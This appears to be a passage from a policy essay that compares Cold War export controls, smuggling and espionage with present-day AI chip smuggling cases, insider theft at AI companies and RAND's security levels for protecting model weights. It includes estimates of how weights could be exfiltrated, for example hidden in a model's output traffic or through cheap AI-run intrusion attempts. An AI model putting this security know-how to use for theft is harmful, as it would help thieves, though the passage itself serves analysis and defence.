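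Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" stretches the term considerably. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export if no code or controlled technology was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think BIS lacks it now. This is weaker evidence, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency may already have.

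Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. If a rival can reproduce some of a model's abilities from enough of its answers, then selling those answers transfers some of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, work backwards from a runnable program to its source code, yet BIS does not treat giving the runnable program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd to apply a stricter standard to a customer who gets neither the program nor its source code.

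The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which an answer could be an export if it contained information necessary to develop some other controlled item. That seems plausible for an answer that explains how to build a controlled weapon component. But the theory would not justify requiring a licence for every question a foreigner asks, and the June letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular outputs. Under the existing rules, answering a foreigner's prompt is probably not an export, though some answers might be.

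The November rule on data centres avoids the issue by requiring a licence to physically ship the chips abroad, depending on who will use them. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that this narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. Because the requirement depends on an export, it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which could close that gap.

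### Whether any allied body agrees AI lists

No allied body does for AI what CoCom did for Cold War technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement comes closest. Its control list includes ASML's most advanced lithography machines, but member states don't have to follow it. Lind and Mastanduno describe the current effort, in which Washington negotiates with each government separately, as "neither multilateral nor institutionalized".

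The United States announced its chip controls before its partners did, and Chinese firms used the time between to stockpile chips, lithography machines and chemicals. The partners' rules also differ. Japan avoids naming China as a target. When Lind and Mastanduno wrote in 2025, South Korea had not passed its own export control law to match the American rules, and none of the partners had anything like the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

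Events in 2026 suggest that the gap remains. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) reports that members of Congress introduced a bill on April 2 to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and bring Dutch and Japanese rules into line with them. In November the Senate was still considering proposals to compel the two countries to match American restrictions, which would be largely unnecessary if all three already shared a binding list. There is even less to coordinate for model weights, because the United States no longer lists them itself.

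Marks wants Washington to organise a new CoCom with effective enforcement, because controls by the United States alone will not be enough against a country as integrated into world trade as China. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom. Most advanced economies now depend heavily on trade with China, so Lind and Mastanduno expect a formal body to force governments to choose sides. South Korea might refuse to join, and Washington would then be tempted to punish it. They also fear that a new body would take on other causes, such as human rights and supply chain security, and lose its members' support.

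The experience of the 1960s suggests a smaller agreement than either a new CoCom or the present series of bilateral deals. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment that advanced chip factories need. If those three agreed to control exports of only that equipment, starting on the same day, they would prevent the stockpiling that followed the first American controls. They would not need South Korea's consent, although South Korean chipmakers with factories in China would probably still ask for exceptions.

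## Smuggled hardware, from machine tools to AI chips

A control list stops only sellers who apply for a licence and describe their goods honestly. The Soviet trade diversion programme, which bought Western production equipment in bulk, relied on sellers who did not apply or who lied about what they were selling.

### Diverters for hire

From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It bought 99 diffusion furnaces one year and 64 more the next, along with 24 machines for growing silicon crystals. American officials thought this equipment was largely responsible for Soviet progress in chipmaking, which they estimated had cut the Western lead from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. But some of the equipment was legal for anyone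 to sell, so smuggling can explain only part of the gain.

Soviet officials left most of the smuggling to Western businessmen, who worked for a negotiated fee or a commission. The two sides often agreed terms in Moscow, and the businessman then chose the front companies, supplier and route himself, so Soviet officers ran little legal risk. The equipment makers rarely knew where their products were going. More than 300 firms in over 30 countries took part. Most routes ran through Europe, and *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) names Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, none of them CoCom members, as important routes.

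CoCom governments tried to catch such sales with paperwork. The importer's government had to certify that the goods would arrive and that the buyer would not re-export them without its approval. Sellers could also ask for a declaration of the goods' intended use, but a plausible front company could easily provide one. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought vigorous law enforcement might work better than counterintelligence against hired diverters, because they were traders working for money rather than agents under Soviet discipline.

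One of them was the West German Richard Müller, who at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. Late in 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers, made by the American company Digital Equipment and useful for designing chips. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought them in the United States. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on the way, but by then Müller had delivered many other orders to Moscow over five years.

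### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The most notorious diversion of the Cold War involved two large, respected manufacturers. Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study for a Norwegian defence institute, dates the first approach to autumn 1979, when the Soviet trading organisation Tekmashimport asked a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, to find a maker of computer-controlled milling machines. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Wrubel connects the order with the American naval spy John Walker, whose ring had warned Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers.

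The Soviet buyers ordered four machines for about $17 million. Each stood two storeys high, weighed at least 100 tonnes and could move along nine axes at once to cut a propeller up to 11 metres across. The buyers insisted that Kongsberg supply the controllers, under a separate contract worth about $2 million, and that both companies deliver better equipment than CoCom allowed.

CoCom restricted exports of machine tools with more than two axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler, two-axis model for a power utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were a two-axis version. Both companies got their licences. Neither country's customs service was equipped to inspect what exporters shipped, so machines as tall as a house left Japan under the name of a different model. The suppliers' engineers helped install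 them at the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists a second, $10.7 million sale, dated April 1983, of four five-axis machines that Toshiba Machine disguised as drilling machines.

Toshiba later argued that others had sold such machines first. A law firm working for its parent company reported that Toshiba employees in the Soviet Union in 1983 had seen similar machines from the French maker Forest Line (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). The company was then fighting a proposed American import ban, so it had a motive to spread the blame, but Norwegian police also found a wider trade. They counted 140 Kongsberg devices that had reached the Soviet Union illegally between 1974 and 1984 (Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*). Most went first to other European companies, which attached them to their own machines and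 re-exported them. Wicken, who puts the number at more than 100, notes that most could control only three axes and hardly improved Soviet production technology. The police also named Forest Line, and American officials later investigated sales that had continued until at least 1986 (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*).

Hitori Kumagai, Wako Koeki's dismissed Moscow representative, wrote to CoCom in December 1985 about the Toshiba sale, which customs inspectors had not discovered. He had allegedly demanded money for his silence, and nobody had paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues, and both accounts may be true.

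Even then, the governments took more than a year to act. Japan learned of the letter that same month, but the Americans considered its response evasive. The Americans told Norway in January 1987, and Norway was sceptical because earlier accusations against Norwegian firms had come to nothing. Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine's offices on April 30, 1987, three days after a Detroit newspaper published the story.

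Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. King's College London puts the estimated cost at more than $100 million, compared with about $28 million for the two sales. The parent company's chairman and president resigned, a court later convicted Toshiba Machine, and the United States imposed its own sanctions. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its sales manager with giving false information. But according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), Norway could bring no more export charges after its two-year limit ran out on June 4, 1987, 18 months after Kumagai's letter.

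Both governments tightened their laws. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, and Norway proposed extending its limitation period to ten. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies panel found Japan's controls far more rigorous than before.

### How much the machines quieted Soviet submarines

One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion to compensate. Some American politicians claimed that the machines had cut submarine noise to a twentieth of its former level. King's College London reports damage estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that none of them can have had much evidence behind it.

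Wicken asks three questions: whether Soviet engineers knew what a quiet propeller should look like, whether they could make one, and how many they could make. He concludes that they probably had the design already. Norwegian and American experts seem to have agreed that Soviet craftsmen could also finish a good propeller by hand, as American yards still largely did. But hand finishing was slow, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines. Automatic milling would let it fit them with quiet propellers much sooner.

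Propellers were also only one source of noise, along with machinery and the flow of water around the hull, and Wicken thinks machinery mattered most. The new submarine classes of the 1980s had better power plants, hulls and coatings. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, said the Soviets had mostly not stolen or bought these advances from the United States. He made an exception for production technology, which is what Toshiba and Kongsberg sold.

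American officials answered Toshiba's point about the French machines by saying that submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". The timing is weak evidence, because new submarine classes were arriving in the same years. There is also some doubt about which machines mattered. Wrubel reports that American officials came to believe the nine-axis machines had been used for aircraft carriers, and that the five-axis machines from the second sale had cut the submarine propellers.

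Nobody in this argument was neutral, since the Pentagon's export control office was defending strict rules in Congress and Toshiba and Norway were trying to avoid sanctions. Wicken worked from published material, and the best data on submarine noise were secret. Still, more of the evidence fits the view that the machines mainly added production capacity than the view that they gave the Soviet Union its first quiet propellers. If that view is right, the sale shortened the time the Soviet navy needed to equip its fleet, but probably by less than seven to ten years.

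### The chip prosecutions

On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company called EarthMade. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced an indictment accusing him of smuggling servers with restricted American AI chips to China. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege Lui and others sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false documents about who would use them. It also reports that EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. No court has yet tested these claims.

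*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds Lui's case to three others. A case in Tampa accounts for $3.89 million, one in Houston for $160 million, and one involving the server maker Supermicro for $510 million. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say three men sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent $510 million worth on to China. Kovar describes all $2.5 billion as bound for China, which would bring the total for the four cases to about $3 billion.

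The $974 million figure covers both admitted and alleged conduct. Faisal counts two guilty pleas among the eleven people charged. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the broker Willy Sun, one of the three men in the Supermicro case, pleaded guilty to four counts in November. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, Steven Chang, is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia, whose chips the servers contained. The five cases EconoTimes covers have produced some judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

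Taiwan has begun prosecutions too. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. The B300 is more advanced than the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Washington has been willing to license for China.

Müller would have recognised the intermediaries, the third country and the false end user. Lui's shipments allegedly left Los Angeles with paperwork that looked valid, because exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not yet require a licence.

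Nobody inspected Toshiba's machines in the 1980s, but people did inspect Supermicro's servers in 2025, which makes the Supermicro case more discouraging in that respect. Supermicro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at dummies because the real servers had already gone to China. The indictment also describes a recording of Sun and others swapping serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection.

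Chips also give the seller's government less leverage over the buyer. The Soviet contract for the milling machines included five years of service and spare parts, and Norway could at least end Kongsberg's support once it learned of the sale. A data centre with smuggled servers also needs repairs and software, but it depends much less on visits from the manufacturer.

### From dollars to chips

Dollar totals are a poor guide to what a buyer could do with the hardware. In one transaction described in the Lui indictment, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. Prosecutors have not named the model, but servers of this class usually hold eight AI chips, so the total would be about 8,500 chips.

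Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, started with about 100,000 chips and was among the largest of its time. Lui's alleged total is about a twelfth of that, but 11 times the number of H200s at which the American rule on remote access applies to a data centre.

A twelfth of a leading cluster is still enough to train a serious model. An H200's official performance score of 15,800 corresponds to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At a sustained 40 percent of that speed, 8,500 H200s could repeat in a little over four months the training of Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The same number of A100s, an older chip about a third as fast, would take more than a year. Both estimates assume that one buyer got all the chips and connected them properly, which the charges do not establish.

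At the same price, $974 million would buy about 28,000 chips, or fewer if the newer servers cost more. That is about 3 percent of the H200s and comparable chips that the United States had approved for Chinese-linked companies by May 2026. For chips of that class, licensing decisions now matter far more than the smuggling that prosecutors have charged, and smuggling matters most for the newer chips that the United States still refuses to license.

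The true volume of smuggling is much harder to estimate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The low end now looks doubtful. If the charges against Lui are true, the $176 million that EarthMade received in 2024 would have paid for about 5,000 chips, so a single dealer would account for half of that minimum. The median is about five times the number of chips in all four American cases combined, even though those cases cover more than one year.

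Prosecuted cases probably cover much less than the total amount smuggled. Prosecutors can charge only what investigators find and can prove. Prosecutions are also slow. Lui was arrested about two years after the last shipments in the indictment. The Kongsberg case shows how large the gap can be. The scandal began with the controllers for four machines, and police found well over a hundred only after going through the company's records. Even the charged amount is not a guaranteed minimum, since some charges may fail in court.

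### Checking where chips are

Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed requiring advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai are about 3,700 kilometres apart. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai, because the round trip would take more than 35 milliseconds.

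Such a check would address the deception alleged in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server has no key and a new sticker does not change the key inside a chip. It would also be cheaper than sending inspectors to count thousands of servers.

The location check would not keep a chip out of China, though. A smuggled chip kept off the internet would not respond, but neither would a broken chip or one in a data centre isolated for good security reasons, so officials would still have to find out why a chip had not responded. A state that has the chip could try to extract the key. Chips already sold without the feature might never get it, and the check would not identify who is renting a chip.

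The main benefit would be earlier discovery. Two of Toshiba's machines were in place by December 1983, two years before Kumagai wrote his letter. Large-scale smuggling depends on repeat orders, and Lui's alleged total equals about 40 shipments the size of the one with 27 servers. If missing replies had led Commerce to stop sales to the buyer after the first few, most of the servers would never have left the United States. Exporters would have to report missing replies promptly and Commerce would have to act on them, but Japan and Norway were both slow to act even with a written tip.

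Rewards for informants would be simpler and need no new hardware. Kumagai went to CoCom only after he failed to get money from the people he was threatening to expose. A government that paid for such information might have heard from him sooner.

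## Theft by insiders and intruders

Smugglers could deliver only what some Western company made and would sell, knowingly or not. No company sold atomic bomb designs or plans for the newest American radars, so Soviet intelligence depended on people who already worked with those secrets.

### What single insiders delivered

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and Communist, began passing British atomic research to the Soviet Union in 1941. He moved to the United States with a British team in late 1943, and from August 1944 he worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in New Mexico. American security officers took the British government's word that he was reliable. In June 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the same laboratory, had offered his services to Soviet intelligence the previous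 autumn, so its officers could check each man's information against the other's.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. By most estimates, spying saved the Soviets one to three years. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the saving at 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which implies a saving of two to three years.

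The main reason to prefer a low estimate is that the Soviet Union was short of plutonium. Its first production reactor started only in June 1948 and took about a year to make enough for a test. A bomb design obtained in 1945 could not speed up that production, although the spies also sent information about reactors and uranium. Soviet physicists also had their own design, tested in 1951, which weighed about half as much as the copy and was nearly twice as powerful. They had given it lower priority because they knew the American design worked, so they might have finished it sooner without a design to copy.

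Later spies worked for money. William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, was in debt after a divorce when he befriended a neighbour, Marian Zacharski, who sold Polish machinery and worked for Polish intelligence. Between 1978 and 1981 Bell received about $110,000 for photographing secret documents, including some on radar that lets a fighter pilot pick out low-flying aircraft against the ground. American officials said that Bell's material had advanced Soviet radar work by about five years. Like the Pentagon's estimate for the Toshiba sale, this figure comes from people who were arguing for tighter security. The five years were also saved in design, and Soviet factories still had to build the radars.

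James Harper, a freelance engineer in Silicon Valley, had no access to secrets himself, but his girlfriend and later wife, Ruby Schuler, was a secretary at Systems Control, which did missile defence research for the US Army. The couple removed documents from her office in the evenings and at weekends, and Harper sold copies to Polish intelligence for about $250,000. The documents included studies of how to protect American nuclear missiles from attack.

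The table sets these four beside Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whose case comes next.

| | Access | Motive | From first theft or sale to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist on the bomb's design | Communist beliefs | About 8 years |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Fear of an American nuclear monopoly | About 6 years, never charged |
| William Bell | Radar engineer with a security clearance | Debts | About 3 years |
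| James Harper | None, except through his partner | Money | About 8 years |
| Linwei Ding | Software engineer | A business of his own in China | Under 2 years |

None of the five had to break through a security system from outside. Background checks would have had to look for something different in each case. A check of Bell's finances might have raised suspicion, but Hall had no debts, and Systems Control had no reason to investigate Harper, who did not work there. The periods in the last column are probably shorter than the true average, because the table can include only people who were exposed. Historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

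### Two recent cases at AI companies

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took thousands of pages of confidential information for the benefit of China. ACS's *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors indicted him about three months later.

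The pages described the chips, networks and software of Google's AI data centres but did not contain model weights. In the terms used for the Cold War items, Ding stole blueprints, and a Chinese company would still have needed engineers and factories to use them. The case is more useful as evidence about detection, because Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies, failed to stop an employee who copied documents to an account on its own cloud service for 11 months.

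In a case now before the courts, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a conference room television on September 30, 2026. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, nine days later. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They also allege that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought his wife's and son's plane tickets home, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Combs (2026) reports in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that a court released him on bond in November and that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case.

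OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. It also said that it had used its own models to work out where the device came from, and that the device had been in place for only a few days. Detection was far quicker than in any of the cases in the table, but a cleaner or a guard can find a hidden recorder, whereas someone who copies a file leaves nothing behind in the room.

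### RAND's attack categories and security levels

The standard framework for judging how well a company protects its weights comes from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways an attacker might get closer to the weights. The list has nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
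- obtaining or misusing genuine passwords and permissions
- defeating the system that checks those permissions
- going around the main defences, for example to a less secure copy
- exploiting features peculiar to AI systems
- reaching networks and data that outsiders cannot normally reach
- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
- working through suppliers
- recruiting, pressuring or placing people

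Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software defences can still lose its model weights to an insider like William Bell.

RAND also sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Experts scored how feasible each of the 38 methods was for each class. Eight were probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may not defend against them.

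Each security level, or SL, is the protection needed to stop the class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, and the table lists a few of the measures each one adds.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
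| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is large. The leading state services can each mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a company at SL3 is exposed to their routine operations as well as to a rare all-out effort. RAND also points out that the cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to what a state will pay to use it. Once an intelligence service has built its tools, using them against one more company costs little.

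RAND's security levels are hard to apply to insiders. RAND puts a disgruntled employee in the same class as a criminal syndicate because stopping either takes a similar investment. But an employee who spies for a foreign intelligence service, as Bell did, may have its equipment and advice. SL3 might stop Ding but fail to stop someone with Bell's access and the support of a modern state.

The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. The levels are therefore a summary of expert opinion from 2024, and nobody has calibrated them against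 a record of attempted thefts.

### Where the developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the article and the replies to it.

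Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments. It said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters, which could not confirm the report.

Anthropic's objection is partly valid, because several SL3 requirements are hard to judge from outside, such as how many people can reach the weights and how their software prevents copying. An outside assessor could miss good defences, but could also miss a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. The lack of access therefore makes the rating less certain but does not show that it is too low.

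Anthropic itself had also conceded in an August risk report that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, was not good enough. It described sophisticated insiders and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer met that standard. A company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, so this is better evidence than the leaked rating. It fits a rating of SL3 or slightly less, depending on how sophisticated the insiders are. *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly describes security across the industry as broadly equivalent to SL3. It also notes that in 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned details of the company's technology.

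OpenAI admitted nothing comparable in its public reply, and the case for rating it at SL3 depends more on the newspaper's sources and on Rosen.

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. All of these could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. Rosen wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise. That would help because a private company cannot easily know which of its suppliers or employees a foreign intelligence service is already targeting.

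### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A weights file is easier to protect than Fuchs's description of the bomb in one respect, because it is enormous. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could move it in about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, the transfer would take about 93 days.

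A company can therefore gain a lot of time by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold its weights. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot remove it. A strict enough limit could also make the theft less worthwhile. At a quarter of a megabit per second, the transfer would take just over a year, and by then the model would probably have fallen behind the frontier.

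A limit on the company's total traffic would do little good, because these machines have to send out answers all day. A token, the unit in which language models produce text, takes up roughly four bytes. If a million people are receiving answers at the same time, at 50 tokens per second each, the service sends out 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief who hid stolen data in 1 percent of that traffic could take a terabyte in under six days.

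Limiting each group of servers that holds a copy of the model makes more sense. A group that serves 500 people needs to send only 0.8 megabits per second, so a limit of 1 megabit per second would not inconvenience them. But a large service runs many such groups, and intruders who controlled 100 of them could copy the whole file in less than a day by taking a different part from each. The company therefore also has to look for suspicious patterns across all the groups. Services that produce images and video need to send far more data, which makes the limit harder to set.

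This may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful prevention that would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to normal service. The arithmetic supports the first group when text models run on separate, well-monitored servers, and the second when a company lets researchers move whole models freely between machines.

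Even a good network limit only delays a theft, so someone still has to notice it in time. Ding copied files for about 11 months. At 1 megabit per second, a thief who went unnoticed for that long could remove the terabyte three and a half times over. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out on portable storage. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so RAND's higher security levels also include guards, inspections and bans on personal devices near the machines.

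Other secrets are too small for any such limit to protect. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up about 6 megabytes, which would pass through the 1-megabit connection in under a minute. A company's training methods and some of its discoveries are about that size. AI companies recently found mathematical weaknesses that could threaten widely used encryption, and the US National Security Agency called them a "significant threat". Faisal points out that an adversary who stole these discoveries could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. Such secrets may fit into a few pages that an employee could memorise. To protect them, the company depends on the loyalty of the people who know them, as Los Alamos did.

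### What SL5 requires

SL5 is the only level RAND designed to resist a state that has made a particular theft a top priority. RAND defines it cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

The model's weights must stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when customers are using the model. Even people with approved access must be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room. Nobody enters alone, and guards inspect devices routinely. The company makes its own critical software and hardware or gets them from an extremely reliable source. Engineers prove mathematically that key hardware components behave as designed. The machines must take the same time to answer every request, because small timing differences can reveal information about what happens inside them.

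Some requirements limit what the company can do in an emergency. It is not allowed to keep a back-up method of recovery in case it loses the encryption keys to the weights. If a fault interrupts the service, engineers are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network to diagnose it. This second rule is demanding for a commercial company, which loses customers when its service is down.

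In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, and sets out a design for SL5 facilities that could be built now with proven technologies.

The design divides the facility into separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow information to travel in only one direction. A diode on the way in lets requests reach the model but cannot carry anything back. Answers must leave by a separate path, which designers can keep narrow and simple enough to check thoroughly. Engineers leave out every feature the facility does not need, since each one might contain a flaw, and use formal methods (mathematical proof) to verify the components most important to security.

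The two conclusions are compatible because the new design does much less than a commercial AI service. It runs finished models on fixed software, with limited connections and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It accepts that these restrictions rule out many other uses, which would include a public chatbot with a million simultaneous users.

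The design also doesn't cover a model's development. A company has to train the model before it can move the weights into such a facility, and researchers then test and adjust it, often with many people working on several copies. RAND's earlier study treated training, research and internal use as separate environments that all need protection. A spy in Fuchs's position would look for the weights in those environments, months before they reached the secure facility. The facility would protect a government's copy of a model, but a thief could still target the developer's copy.

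### If skilled intrusion becomes cheap

In its scale, RAND assumed that only well-resourced groups would find new flaws in hardened systems, because in 2024 that took teams of experts. AI models that can find such flaws would make this skill less scarce. When Anthropic protested against the June export directive, it said that public models could already find the software flaws at issue. Even after finding a flaw, though, an intruder must reach the weights and get them out unnoticed.

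Suppose a model could carry out an entire theft attempt for $200, with a 1 percent chance of success. A thief could afford to try many times. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 minus 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 63 percent. Those 100 attempts would cost $20,000, less than a fifth of what Polish intelligence paid Bell, even before adjusting for inflation. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since defenders who notice one will repair the weakness and watch for the next. The calculation mainly shows why a company needs to detect failed attacks as well as block them.

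If skilled intrusion did become that cheap, a company's rating could fall while its defences stayed the same. SL3 is supposed to stop criminal syndicates, but a syndicate that could rent the skills of a state's hackers would be more capable than RAND assumed. The other routes on RAND's list would change less, because entering a data centre still requires a person, and placing an agent among a company's staff still takes patience and money. But those routes may matter less if thieves can hack in cheaply instead.

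A developer can monitor its customers and restrict what its model does for them, which offers some protection. RAND warns that someone who stole the weights could escape both the monitoring and the restrictions. A thief with enough chips to run one highly capable stolen model would therefore have a better tool for stealing the next.

Defenders can use the same models and have the advantage of inspecting their own systems first. RAND already expects a company at SL4 to look for unknown flaws itself, and if a search cost only a few hundred dollars, the company could repeat it after every change to its network. These searches would help most with software and would not have stopped an insider with office keys, such as Ruby Schuler.

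## Losses through publications, visits, paid access and open weights

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 Western documents Soviet collectors acquired each year were unclassified. Collectors could get many of these by ordering a report or attending a lecture. AI companies lose ideas and abilities in comparable ways, through published papers, departing employees, paying customers and models they give away.

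### Reports, lectures and factory tours

The American government published much of this material. From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, NASA documents and studies by its contractors were the Soviet Union's most important unclassified source on aerospace. The documents on the space shuttle covered its airframe, materials, flight computers and engines, and included computer programs for analysing the design. American officials thought these documents saved Soviet engineers years of research and testing on the Soviet shuttle, which was very similar.

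Soviet officials also identified at least 35 scientific conferences in the late 1970s as likely sources for military research. They rated the International Radar Conference the most valuable because it helped them improve circuits for satellite and aircraft radars. By Soviet estimates, seven of the most useful conferences together saved about 100 man-years. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter probably saved more than 1,000 man-years.

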